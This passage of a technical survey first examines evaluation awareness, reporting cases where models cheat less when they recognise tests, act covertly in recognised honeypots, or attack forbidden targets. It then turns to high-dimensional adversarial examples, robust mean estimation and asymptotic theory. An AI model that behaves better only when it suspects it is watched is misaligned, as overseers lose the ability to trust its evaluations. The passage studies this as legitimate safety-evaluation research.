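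### Recognising a test

A good score can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Researchers usually measure this by looking for statements in the model's written reasoning, such as a comment that a scenario seems fake. They can also look for signs in the network's internal activity, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

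Developers' system cards from 2026 contain very different rates. The Claude figures below come from the Claude Mythos 5.2 card, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes and criticises.

| Model | Where researchers looked | Share showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Written reasoning in Apollo's tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, same reasoning effort | Written reasoning in Apollo's tests | 41.1% |
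| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Written reasoning in Apollo's tests | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Written reasoning in simulated office coding | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning in simulated office coding | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Internal activity in automated audits | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Internal activity in automated audits | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Internal activity in automated audits | 36% |
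| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal activity in automated audits | 43% |

The rates are comparable only within each kind of test. Anthropic's measure is stricter in one respect, because it counts a conversation only if the awareness seems to influence one of the model's choices. Astra's rate is also at least three quarters lower in the coding simulation, which OpenAI built from real tasks, than in Apollo's honeypots, so awareness depends partly on the test.

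Signs of awareness are increasing at both companies. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the highlights of the next OpenAI card. According to those highlights, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra but scored similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading and harder over time, and concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. This conclusion would follow if awareness improved this model's scores, but the rate of awareness can't show whether it did.

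Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model is aware, $m_a$ its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and $m_u$ its rate in the others. The test measures

$$r=a\,m_a+(1-a)\,m_u .$$

If the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, $m_a=m_u$ and the score is accurate even when the model recognises every test. cheema calls this evaluation invariance and complains that Anthropic reported how common test awareness was but gave little or no estimate of its effect.

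The formula also limits how far awareness can distort the measured rate. In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when aware, and its rate when unaware is $r/(1-a)$. With 41.1 percent awareness, a measured rate of 2 percent could then correspond to a rate of 3.4 percent when unaware. If the model did not fail in 500 runs, only about 295 of them would count, which raises the upper bound on its failure rate from 0.6 to 1 percent. These corrections are modest, but they assume that the aware and unaware runs are otherwise alike and that the model's written reasoning reveals all its awareness. If the model recognised 99 percent of the tests without mentioning it in its reasoning, only 5 of the 500 runs would count and the bound would be 45 percent.

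Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra was often aware of being tested and Apollo had little time for testing. This caution makes sense if Astra often didn't state its awareness, but would be too pessimistic if the 41 percent figure covered every case.

### Measuring the effect of awareness

One way to estimate the effect of test awareness is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous author peralice added one line to the top of a honeypot, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without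 it and 53 percent with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison uses only one honeypot.

Even 34 percent may understate how often Fable 5.2 would cheat if it suspected nothing, because it may have recognised some of the tests without the extra line. If it recognised the test in 40 percent of runs and cheated in 7 percent of those, its rate in the other runs would be 52 percent, close to that of the older model. The 40 percent is hypothetical, since nobody measured it, but the example shows how an apparent improvement between versions could come largely from the newer model recognising that it was being tested.

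Researchers can also interfere with the network's internal activity. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card that describes suppressing an internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations. The model then mentioned being in a test less often, and its misbehaviour increased moderately. This is more direct evidence that awareness of being tested had improved the score, although suppressing the signal could also disturb other behaviour.

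Statements in a model's reasoning are a less reliable guide to whether awareness of a test affected its behaviour. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts* analyses 32,000 responses from six models and reports that prompt wording predicted changes in refusals better than the models' expressed awareness of being tested. The analysis is correlational, but it suggests that excluding runs in which a model mentions a test may not remove the effect of awareness.

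OpenAI tried such a removal in its coding simulation. On 54,218 tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, so Astra had 53 percent fewer. Among tasks on which neither model expressed awareness, Astra had about 57 percent fewer. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's lower count, but awareness that the models didn't express might. The grader might also have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour, because it relied partly on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's.

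A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make it look worse than it is. In AISI's hacking exercise, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked outside targets only when it correctly judged them to be fake, the 12 percent rate would overstate the danger to real ones. AISI is cautious about this explanation because other models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking it. Models can also misbehave in scenarios they recognise as tests. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's model Muse Spark called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" and still acted covertly in them.

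One of Astra's best results comes from a test in which OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking problems and hid a second copy of the answer in a honeypot, a nearby system they were not supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the situation is contrived and that Astra reasoned about its grading at least half the time. According to OpenAI's card, most of this reasoning was about whether the problem was meant to be impossible, while Sol, the model that attacked the honeypot, also reasoned about how it was constructed. Awareness of the test is therefore a poor explanation of the difference on its own. A better reason not to generalise from Astra's result is that it did attack forbidden targets in AISI's exercise, which used a different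 hacking scenario and different instructions.

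## What experiments in a few dimensions can show

A toy problem for a classifier leaves out most of the dimensions of real data, much as a honeypot leaves out most of what surrounds a language model in real use. The invented team's data have 10 coordinates, while a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 and a typical ImageNet input has 150,528.

Suppose the team moves its two clouds to 10,000 dimensions and keeps the same distance between the centres and the same 5,000 training points. A flat boundary midway between the two class averages now scores 84 percent instead of 92, because small errors in 10,000 estimated coordinates add up and tilt the boundary. Gaussian noise of strength 0.45 still lowers accuracy by only about 2 points, so that part of the team's result still holds. Resistance to an adversary looks much worse than resistance to noise. A typical noise vector is now 45 units long, but a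 push of about 1 unit straight at the boundary reduces accuracy to around 50 percent. In 10 dimensions, the noise vector and the push that reduced accuracy this much were about equally long.

### Why errors get closer

The effect is easiest to see on a sphere of radius 1. The squares of a point's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about $1/\sqrt n$ in size. Any direction can be chosen as "north", and a point's height above the equator is its coordinate in that direction. In many dimensions, nearly all points therefore lie close to the equator, whichever direction is north.

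Suppose a classifier gets 1 percent of the sphere wrong. Its errors are as far as possible from the other points, on average, when they form a cap around one pole. In 3 dimensions, the cap covers only heights above 0.98, far from most of the sphere. In 500 dimensions, it must extend down to a height of about 0.10 to include 1 percent of the points, so its edge is just above the equator, close to almost all the other points.

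| Dimension | Points within 0.1 of the equator | Average distance to a cap holding 1% of the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 10% | 1.19 |
| 100 | 68% | 0.23 |
| 500 | 97% | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | Practically all | 0.023 |

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, turn this into a theorem. If a model classifies a share $p$ of the sphere correctly, with $p$ at least one half, and $E$ is the set of points it gets wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error satisfies

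$$d(E) \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and the $O$ allows for a constant factor. Their simulations of actual caps put that factor close to 1. For $p=0.99$ the numerator is 2.33, which gives the last three distances in the table. The formula relies on a single coordinate following a bell curve, and this fails when $n$ is very small. On a circle it gives 1.65, but the true average is 1.25.

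The theorem sets only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. If the errors were scattered widely, a model could have an error rate far below 1 percent and still have an error close to every point. The distances are also relative to the size of the sphere. For Gaussian data with variance 1 in every coordinate, the distance to a 1 percent error region can be about 2.3 in any number of dimensions. But the length of a typical data point is roughly $\sqrt n$, so 2.3 becomes a smaller fraction of that length as the number of dimensions $n$ grows.

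### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to tell which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, so any boundary that stays between them classifies every point correctly. In 500 dimensions, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new points, 10 million from each sphere.

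They also searched for errors with projected gradient descent, the method that Mądry and colleagues used. The search started from random points on the inner sphere and stopped at the first mistake. It stayed on that sphere, so every error it found was a legitimate member of the class. The average distance to an error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

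The zero-failure bound for 10 million trials puts the error rate on the inner sphere below about 3 in 10 million. At that rate, the theorem would allow an average distance to the nearest error of up to 0.22, so the network's errors were only somewhat closer than they had to be. Sixty other networks, covering three designs and five training set sizes, also came close to the limit while their error rates were still high enough to measure.

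In lower dimensions, the same search gave a very different picture:

| Dimension | Result of the search |
|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90 | No errors found |
| 100 | Errors at an average distance of about 0.7 |
| 500 | Errors at an average distance of 0.18 |

Someone who had stopped at 90 dimensions would have had nine results in a row with no errors, in both random tests and a guided search. The natural conclusion would have been that an ordinary network learns this task perfectly, and no trend in the results would have suggested otherwise.

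That conclusion might be true below 100 dimensions, but a failed search can't prove it, and this search used only 100 starting points, with up to 1,000 steps from each. Testing more random points would hardly help because, by the theorem, errors at an average distance of 0.7 in 100 dimensions can make up less than one in 100 billion points on the sphere. A test with 20 million points would almost certainly miss them.

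Nor does the comparison isolate geometry. Fifty million points cover a circle densely but leave a 500-dimensional sphere almost empty, so the networks in higher dimensions had a harder learning problem as well as a different shape of space. Gilmer and colleagues have some evidence on this from a simpler network. After a rotation of the coordinates, it computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i z_i^2$$

and assigns the point to the inner sphere if the total is below 1. It is free of errors exactly when every weight $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2$, or 0.59, and 1. With 50 million training points in 500 dimensions, all the weights ended up in that range. With one million, more than half were outside it, although the network still made no mistakes on 20 million random points. High dimension made errors hard to notice, but it didn't make them inevitable.

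A small calculation shows how so many wrong weights can go unnoticed. Suppose half the weights are 1.1 and the other half 0.5, all of them wrong. In 2 dimensions, this classifier gets 26 percent of points wrong, which anyone would notice. In 500 dimensions, the wrong weights average out. The total is nearly always close to 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, and the chance of an error on a random point is far below one in a trillion. Yet a typical inner point is only 0.36 from a point the classifier gets wrong, which an adversary can reach by enlarging the coordinates with weight 1.1 and shrinking the rest. For someone relying on random points, the low-dimensional test therefore reveals more.

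Even experiments in 500 dimensions may be a poor guide to images. Gilmer and colleagues tested their idea on MNIST's handwritten digits by constructing an error region that contains 1 percent of the images and is an average distance of 6.6 from an image. For a standard network with an error rate of 0.7 percent, the average distance to an error was 1.3. The construction shows that errors can be about five times farther away than the network's were, so the geometry that explains most of the result on spheres leaves much of the result on digits unexplained. The digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others, whereas a sphere is the same in every direction.

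### Estimating an average

Robust statistics has a similar problem with dimension, even without neural networks. Suppose the clean data are Gaussian with variance 1 in each of $d$ coordinates, a share $e$ of the points is corrupted, and we want to estimate the true mean. In one dimension the median does this well. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) shows that for small $e$ the median's error is at most about $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,e$.

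The obvious extension is the coordinatewise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately. If the corruption pushes every coordinate equally, the error in each is still small, but by Pythagoras the total distance from the true mean is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e\,\sqrt d .$$

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also have an error of order $e\sqrt d$, however much data there is. An error of order $e$ is possible in any dimension, but until 2016 the known methods for achieving it took far too long to run.

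Corrupted points can be hard to detect because each one may look normal on its own. In 400 dimensions, a typical clean point is about 20 units from the true mean. A corrupted point that is 1 unit above the mean in every coordinate is also 20 units away, so discarding distant points won't catch it. The corrupted points stand out as a group because they all lie in the same direction from the mean. Along that direction, the clean points have a standard deviation of 1, so the corrupted points are 20 standard deviations out.

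A newer method, the filter, uses this. It finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance in that direction is no larger than clean data could plausibly produce, it returns the ordinary mean. Otherwise it discards points that lie too far out along that direction and starts again.

The table shows the results of applying these methods to the example, with 10 percent of the points 1 unit too high in every coordinate. The calculations use 1,000 data points per dimension and a filter that starts discarding points when the variance exceeds $1+3e\log(1/e)$, which is 1.69 here. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) describes an implementation with this threshold. The first three rows leave out sampling error, which is about 0.03 for the mean in both dimensions.

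| | 2 dimensions | 400 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Largest variance in any direction | 1.08 | 36.9 |
| Error of the plain mean | 0.14 | 2.0 |
| Error of the coordinatewise median | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Error of the filter | 0.14 | About 0.03, from sampling alone |

In 2 dimensions, the filter discards nothing and gives the same answer as the plain mean, so a researcher who compared the two would see no reason to prefer the more complicated method. In 400 dimensions, the corruption does 14 times as much damage to the mean, but a method that tests the right direction can now detect it easily. The coordinatewise median, which is supposed to be robust, does worse than the mean in both cases.

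In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2017) ran the comparison with subtler corruption. They tested seven values of the dimension, from 100 to 400, corrupted 10 percent of the data, and increased the sample size in proportion to the dimension to keep sampling error constant. The true mean was 1 in every coordinate. Half of the corrupted points had coordinates of 0 or 1 at random. The other half were zero in all but two coordinates, one of which was sometimes as large as 12.

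Error grew with dimension for the plain mean, the geometric median, a simple rule for discarding outliers, and a method based on random subsets of the data. The filter's error was almost identical to that of the mean of the clean points, which is roughly the best possible. Diakonikolas and colleagues report the same pattern for every non-trivial kind of corruption they tried, though they chose the kinds themselves and designed the filter.

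The experiment starts at 100 dimensions and leaves out the coordinatewise median, but the corruption is simple enough to calculate what a study in fewer dimensions would have found. In 2 dimensions, the corruption moves the plain mean by 0.26 and the coordinatewise median by only 0.07, so the median looks like an excellent solution. In 400 dimensions, it moves the mean by 1.52 and the median by 1.39, so the median's advantage falls from nearly three quarters to 8 percent.

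High-dimensional experiments can mislead too if they have unusually plentiful data. Diakonikolas and colleagues had 1,000 points per dimension. Anderson and Phillips tested the filter with 500 points in 500 dimensions, again with 10 percent corrupted, and its average error over five runs was 13.5, compared with 2.5 for the plain mean. With so few points, even clean data vary a lot in some direction by chance. The largest variance is about

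$$\left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of points. This is 4 when $n=d$, well above the threshold of 1.69, so the filter went on throwing away good data. Once Anderson and Phillips put the $\sqrt{d/n}$ term into the threshold, the error fell to 1.07, and the clean points alone would give about 1.05. The term practically vanishes when data are plentiful, which is presumably why nobody had missed it. Dimension matters here mainly in relation to the amount of data, and a test that raises both together can't show what happens when only one of them rises.

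### Whether high dimension rules out robustness

The theorem about the spheres proves that errors must be close if they make up a fixed share of the sphere. A classifier could still be robust in high dimensions if its errors became rarer as the dimension grew, but they would have to become rarer very quickly. To keep the average distance to the nearest error at 0.23, an error rate of 1 percent in 100 dimensions would have to fall to about one in 10 million in 500 dimensions, and to roughly $10^{-120}$ in 10,000.

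Such rates are plausible for a method that suits the problem. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) describes one for the same two spheres. In high dimensions, two random points on a sphere of radius $r$ are almost always about $r\sqrt2$ apart. Two points on the inner sphere are therefore about 1.41 apart and two on the outer sphere about 1.84, while points on different spheres are about 1.64 apart. If the method links all training points closer than about 1.49, those on the inner sphere form one connected group and those on the outer sphere remain isolated. It can classify a new point by its links to the training points. A small perturbation changes these distances too little to affect the classification, and the chance of an error falls exponentially with dimension.

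This method would fail a low-dimensional test. On a circle, the distance between two points can be anything from zero to the diameter, so the links would be little help in telling which circle a point is on. Researchers who tried the method in 2 dimensions would probably give up on it, even though it works better as the number of dimensions grows. However, Garg and colleagues prove their result only for perturbations up to 0.0375, about a fifth of the average distance at which the search fooled Gilmer and colleagues' network. Their proof also leaves the constants unspecified, so it doesn't show how well the method would do in 500 dimensions.

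Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) give a more general answer in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They call a class of data concentrated if all but a share $\delta$ of it fits in a region of volume at most $C e^{-n\epsilon}$, for some constant $C$. They prove that a classifier can resist perturbations of size $\epsilon$ on all but a share $\delta$ of inputs only if at least one class is concentrated.

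A point is safe only if it lies more than $\epsilon$ inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class, and most of the volume of a high-dimensional region is close to the boundary. Removing a layer 0.01 thick from every face of a cube with sides of length 1 leaves 96 percent of the area in 2 dimensions, but only 0.03 percent of the volume in 400 dimensions. If the cube is the region for one class and the data fill it evenly, nearly all of them are in the outer layer, within reach of an adversary who can move them by 0.01. They can be safe only if they are concentrated in the small part that remains.

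Concentration alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. If at most a fraction $\gamma$ of each class lies within $2\epsilon$ of the regions where the other classes are concentrated, some classifier is robust to perturbations of size $\epsilon$ on all but a fraction $\delta+\gamma$ of inputs.

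One of their examples shows how much robustness depends on where the data lie, even when the class regions and the classifier stay the same. Class 1 occupies a small cap on a sphere, reaching 0.1 from a central point, and class 2 covers the rest. They arrange class 1 so that every distance from the centre up to 0.1 is equally common. A perturbation of 0.01 can then push only 10 percent of class 1 out of the cap, in any dimension. If class 1 instead filled the cap evenly, the figure would be about 19 percent in 3 dimensions and practically 100 percent in 500, where almost all of the cap lies near its edge.

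These results establish that a robust classifier can exist, but they don't provide a general way to find one. It is also unclear how well real images meet the conditions. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured this by shrinking the same photographs to several resolutions. They enclosed each class in a box and found that its volume fell at least exponentially as the number of pixels rose. For images like these, the theorems that supposedly make adversarial examples inevitable give a probability below zero, which is uninformative. The volumes are only approximate, because they had to generate dozens of altered copies of each photograph to have more images than coordinates. The boxes also can't show whether the classes are separate from one another.

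They then attacked 192 trained networks, and higher resolution consistently made the attacks easier. For a ResNet-50 with adversarial training that classified vegetable seeds, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90 percent of images fell by a factor of 5.6 between 64×64 and 400×400 pixels. But the larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total length of the perturbation rose by a factor of about 2.6. Change per pixel is the more sensible measure of what a person would notice, but an adversary limited to a fixed total length would find the larger images harder to attack. Whether robustness falls with dimension therefore depends on which distance is held fixed.

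### Intrinsic dimension

If images occupy such a small part of the space of possible inputs, a test in a few dimensions may be realistic. *GradID* (2025) defines the intrinsic dimension of a dataset as the smallest number of quantities needed to describe the data locally. A set of photographs of one cup on a turntable has thousands of pixels per image but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the angle of the turntable determines every pixel.

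Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated this number for the classes in CIFAR-10. One of their measures, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the data along their main directions:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

One measure of a dataset's dimension equals 2 if the data vary equally in two directions and not at all in the others. For a typical class of photographs with 3,072 coordinates each, this measure was about 10, and another, based on the distances between neighbouring images, was about 20. ImageNet's images are much larger, but a class still had only about 20 dimensions.

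A 20-dimensional experiment is still not a good substitute, because the network accepts any input with 3,072 coordinates. Salvatore and colleagues started from images of pure noise and adjusted them until a standard network was at least 90 percent confident that they showed a particular object, such as a cat. These images had a participation ratio of about 3,060. The figure may partly reflect the starting noise, since an image that needs only a slight adjustment keeps most of its randomness. But in that case, images that the network confidently classifies as cats would lie close to almost any point in the input space. An adversary can use all the directions in which real photographs never vary, and a test whose data have only 20 coordinates leaves those directions out.

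Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 networks and found that those with lower-dimensional "cat" regions tended to be more robust. The networks differed in other ways too, so the correlation doesn't show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust. Even in the most robust networks, the dimension of the "cat" region was far from that of real photographs.

For some methods, the intrinsic dimension does set the difficulty. *GradID* cites a proof by Amsaleg and colleagues that when a classifier labels a point by its nearest neighbours, the expected perturbation needed to change the label is inversely proportional to the intrinsic dimension. For such methods, a test with 20-dimensional data could be a fair model of photographs, provided the dimension is the only relevant difference between them.

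Whether a low-dimensional simulation is adequate depends as much on the kind of stress as on the method. Turning the cup or changing the light in a photograph produces another realistic photograph, so the stress stays within the few dimensions in which the data already vary, and a low-dimensional simulation can be adequate. Sensor noise and adversarial perturbations move an image in every direction at once, so testing them requires the full number of coordinates. It also requires a realistic arrangement of the data within those coordinates, because evenly filled cubes and spheres can make robustness look harder to achieve than it is.

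Some real problems have few dimensions. An instrument with three sensors gives three numbers, so a test in three dimensions includes every input. D'Amour and colleagues' epidemic model has two unknown parameters, whether the case counts come from a simulation or a real outbreak. Adding parameters to the simulation would have made it look more serious, but the experiment would then have tested a different model.

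## Asymptotic theorems and finite experiments

Nobody can run an experiment at every size, so researchers often rely on theorems for the sizes they have not tested. Many of these are asymptotic results, which describe a limit in which the amount of data, the dimension or the model grows without bound. The answer can depend on which of these grows fastest. The invented team's boundary runs midway between the two class averages. With a large number $n$ of training points in $d$ dimensions, its accuracy is close to

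$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.405^2}{\sqrt{1.405^2+d/n}}\right).$$

| What grows | Accuracy in the limit |
|---|---|
| The data, in a fixed number of dimensions | 92% |
| Both, with twice as many dimensions as data points | 84% |
| The dimension, with a fixed amount of data | 50% |

All three limits are correct, but only the second gives a good prediction for the earlier case of 5,000 points in 10,000 dimensions, where $d/n$ is 2. Letting the data grow first and then the dimension gives 92 percent, while the opposite order gives a classifier no better than guessing.

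### A limit and a bound for the same quantity

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, and a test on $n$ independent inputs gives a measured failure rate $\hat p$. Let

$$Z_n=\frac{\sqrt n\,(\hat p-p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

By the central limit theorem, the probability that $Z_n\le z$ tends to $\Phi(z)$ as $n$ grows. This is why testers usually treat the error in a score as following a bell curve, but the theorem gives no size at which the approximation becomes accurate. The Berry–Esseen theorem limits the error at every size. For a failure rate, it gives

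$$\big|\mathbb P(Z_n\le z)-\Phi(z)\big|\;\le\;\frac{0.4748}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{(1-p)^2+p^2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\quad\text{for every } n \text{ and } z.$$

The table compares this bound with the largest error that actually occurs, in percentage points of probability.

| Test inputs | Failure rate 50%: actual error | Bound | Failure rate 1%: actual error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 23.6 | 46.8 |
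| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 8.3 | 14.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.7 |

With 100 inputs, the bell curve approximates the distribution of the observed failure rate well for a model that fails half the time, but badly for one that fails 1 percent of the time. For the second model, the usual 95 percent confidence interval contains the true failure rate in only 63 percent of tests. Most of the misses come from tests with no failures, where the interval contains only zero.

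For rare failures, the bound is about twice the actual error, and it depends on $p$, which the test is supposed to measure. But it also shows that no single test size is enough for every failure rate. If $p$ is $1/n$, a test finds no failures about 37 percent of the time, however large $n$ becomes. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep learning theory, therefore separates the value of a limit from the speed at which finite models approach it. If a method reaches 84 percent accuracy in the limit and users need 80 percent, the theorem helps them only at sizes where accuracy is within 4 points of the limit.

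### Equal models and an aimed shift

D'Amour and colleagues used a limit to study underspecification in a random-feature model. This is a small neural network whose $N$ hidden units keep their random initial weights $W$. Training fits only the output weights $\hat\theta$, so the prediction is

$$f_W(x)=\hat\theta^{\top}\sigma(Wx),$$

where $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero. The inputs are random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the right answer is a linear function, $\beta_0^{\top}x$. The number of training points, the number of hidden units and the dimension all grow, while the ratios between them stay fixed.

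In the limit, two models with independently drawn $W$ have the same ordinary error. Over a wide range of network sizes, however, their mistakes are almost uncorrelated. D'Amour and colleagues exploit this by adding the same small vector, of length $\Delta$, to every test input. They aim it at one particular model, with weights $W_0$. Let $v$ be the part of $W^{\top}\hat\theta$ at right angles to $\beta_0$, and $v_0$ the same part for the targeted model. A perfect model would have no such part, because moving an input in that direction doesn't change the right answer. A shift along $v_0$ raises a model's mean squared error by about

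$$\Delta^2\mu_1^2\,\frac{\langle v,v_0\rangle^2}{\|v_0\|^2},$$

where $\mu_1$ is the average slope of $\sigma$, here one half.

The targeted model's error roughly triples, while an independently drawn model's error hardly changes. The factor of three depends on the length of the shift. A shift half as long would multiply the error by only 1.5.

The shift has little effect on the other model largely because there are so many dimensions. If $v$ and $v_0$ were vectors of equal length pointing in unrelated directions, the squared cosine of the angle between them would average $1/(d-1)$. A shift that tripled one model's error would then raise the other's by 2.5 percent in 80 dimensions but double it in 3. The actual overlap differs somewhat because both models learn from the same training data, which D'Amour and colleagues' formula takes into account.

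By the same calculation, in 80 dimensions, a shift of the same length in a random direction at right angles to $\beta_0$ would raise even the targeted model's error by only 2.5 percent on average. The analysis is good evidence that models with equal scores can respond very differently to some shift, but weak evidence that they will do so under natural shifts, which are not chosen to target a particular model.

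The theory gives no rate for its error terms, so it can't show whether the 80 dimensions used in the simulations are enough. It also lets the dimension grow before a penalty on the weights shrinks to zero, whereas the simulated models had no penalty. The prediction for the untargeted model depends on a step that D'Amour and colleagues only sketch. These gaps gave them good reason to run simulations. Each point on the plot is an average of 50 random draws, and the averages follow the theoretical curves, which suggests that none of the gaps matters much for the average at 80 dimensions.

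### Why an average does not predict one run

An average over many runs can match a theory even when single runs vary widely. Suppose the shift multiplies the targeted model's error by 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between runs. An average of 50 runs would have a standard error of only 0.14, so it would lie close to the theoretical curve, but about a third of single runs would fall below 2 or above 4. In a more extreme case, the shift could leave the error unchanged in 90 percent of runs and multiply it by 21 in the rest. The average would again be 3, but no single run would be close to 3.

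For ordinary error, D'Amour and colleagues' theory does cover single draws, because the random part of each model's error tends to zero, but it doesn't give the size of that part in 80 dimensions. It would help to plot the 50 results separately and to repeat this at several sizes, because the spread may not shrink steadily; in Zhan and colleagues' experiments, it grew before it fell.

### Infinitely wide networks

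Researchers have also studied the limit in which a network's hidden layers become infinitely wide while the dataset stays the same. In this limit, with suitable training, the network behaves like a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. The measure of similarity, called the kernel, stays fixed during training. For networks trained by gradient descent, it is the neural tangent kernel.

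In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) compared infinite-width kernels with real networks on CIFAR-10. Their fully connected network had 2,048 units per layer, and their convolutional networks had 512 channels per layer. They also averaged the predictions of 64 networks with different seeds.

| Type of network | One finite network | Average of 64 networks' predictions | Neural tangent kernel |
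|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8% | about 58% | 58.1% |
| Convolutional, without pooling | 56.7% | about 67% | 66.6% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80.3% | about 84% | 77.0% |

In the first two rows, the kernel closely approximates the combined prediction of 64 networks but overstates the accuracy of a single network by about 10 points. Much of that gap comes from random initial weights, which still influence a network's predictions after training. The kernel calculation removes this variation by using the average prediction. In the third row, a single finite network with pooling, which averages the network's features over the whole image, beats the kernel by 3 points.

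Common training choices can also make networks behave differently from their kernels, even at large widths. When Lee and colleagues scaled the weights a second way, the convolutional network without pooling scored 60.7 percent and its kernel 66.8 percent. Adding a penalty on large weights and stopping training early raised the network to 75.9 percent. The limit theorem remains true, but its assumptions exclude this kind of training, so making the network wider would not make the theorem apply. Under the same scaling, accuracy was highest at an intermediate width, so a researcher who tested only narrower networks would have seen steady improvement and wrongly expected it to continue.

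A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position in an image, which should help when an object moves. In the infinite-width limit, this sharing has no effect on the output of a network without pooling. When Lee and colleagues shifted the test images, their wide convolutional network lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, while a network with 128 channels and a penalty on its weights lost accuracy much more slowly. Someone who relied on the infinite-width theory would have underestimated the narrower network's robustness to these shifts.

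*Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2019) traces a related weakness to the fixed kernel, which prevents infinite Bayesian networks from learning new representations of their data. More recent theory covers some networks that do learn features, but Zhao describes the transition between fixed and learned features as only partly understood.

### Bounds that hold at finite size

For random-feature models, theorists have since moved beyond pure limits. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, point out that the fixed ratios in earlier work are artificial, because anyone with one dataset and one model has three numbers and no ratio that stays fixed. They prove a bound that doesn't need such ratios. With $n$ training points, $p$ random features and a penalty $\lambda>0$ on the weights, the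 test error $\mathcal R$ is close to a computable value $\mathsf R_{n,p}$:

$$|\mathcal R-\mathsf R_{n,p}|\le C\,\mathcal E(n,p)\,\mathsf R_{n,p}.$$

The bound holds with probability at least $1-n^{-D}-p^{-D}$, where $D$ can be any positive number and the constant $C$ depends on $D$. In typical cases, $\mathcal E(n,p)$ shrinks like $n^{-1/2}+p^{-1/2}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Because the result applies to individual draws of the data and weights, it covers a single run, which a result about the average would not.

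The bound still can't guarantee that the formula is accurate in a particular experiment, because $C$ and the minimum size are unspecified. The logarithms also make one of the two terms in $\mathcal E$ large. It is at least $\log^{7/2}(n)/\sqrt n$, which is about 24 when $n$ is 10,000 and falls below 1 only when $n$ exceeds a billion. If $C$ were 1, the bound would be useless for most real datasets. But the formula may be far more accurate than the bound guarantees. Defilippis and colleagues confirm its predictions numerically on real and synthetic data, and *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) notes that even purely asymptotic formulas often work well at finite sizes.

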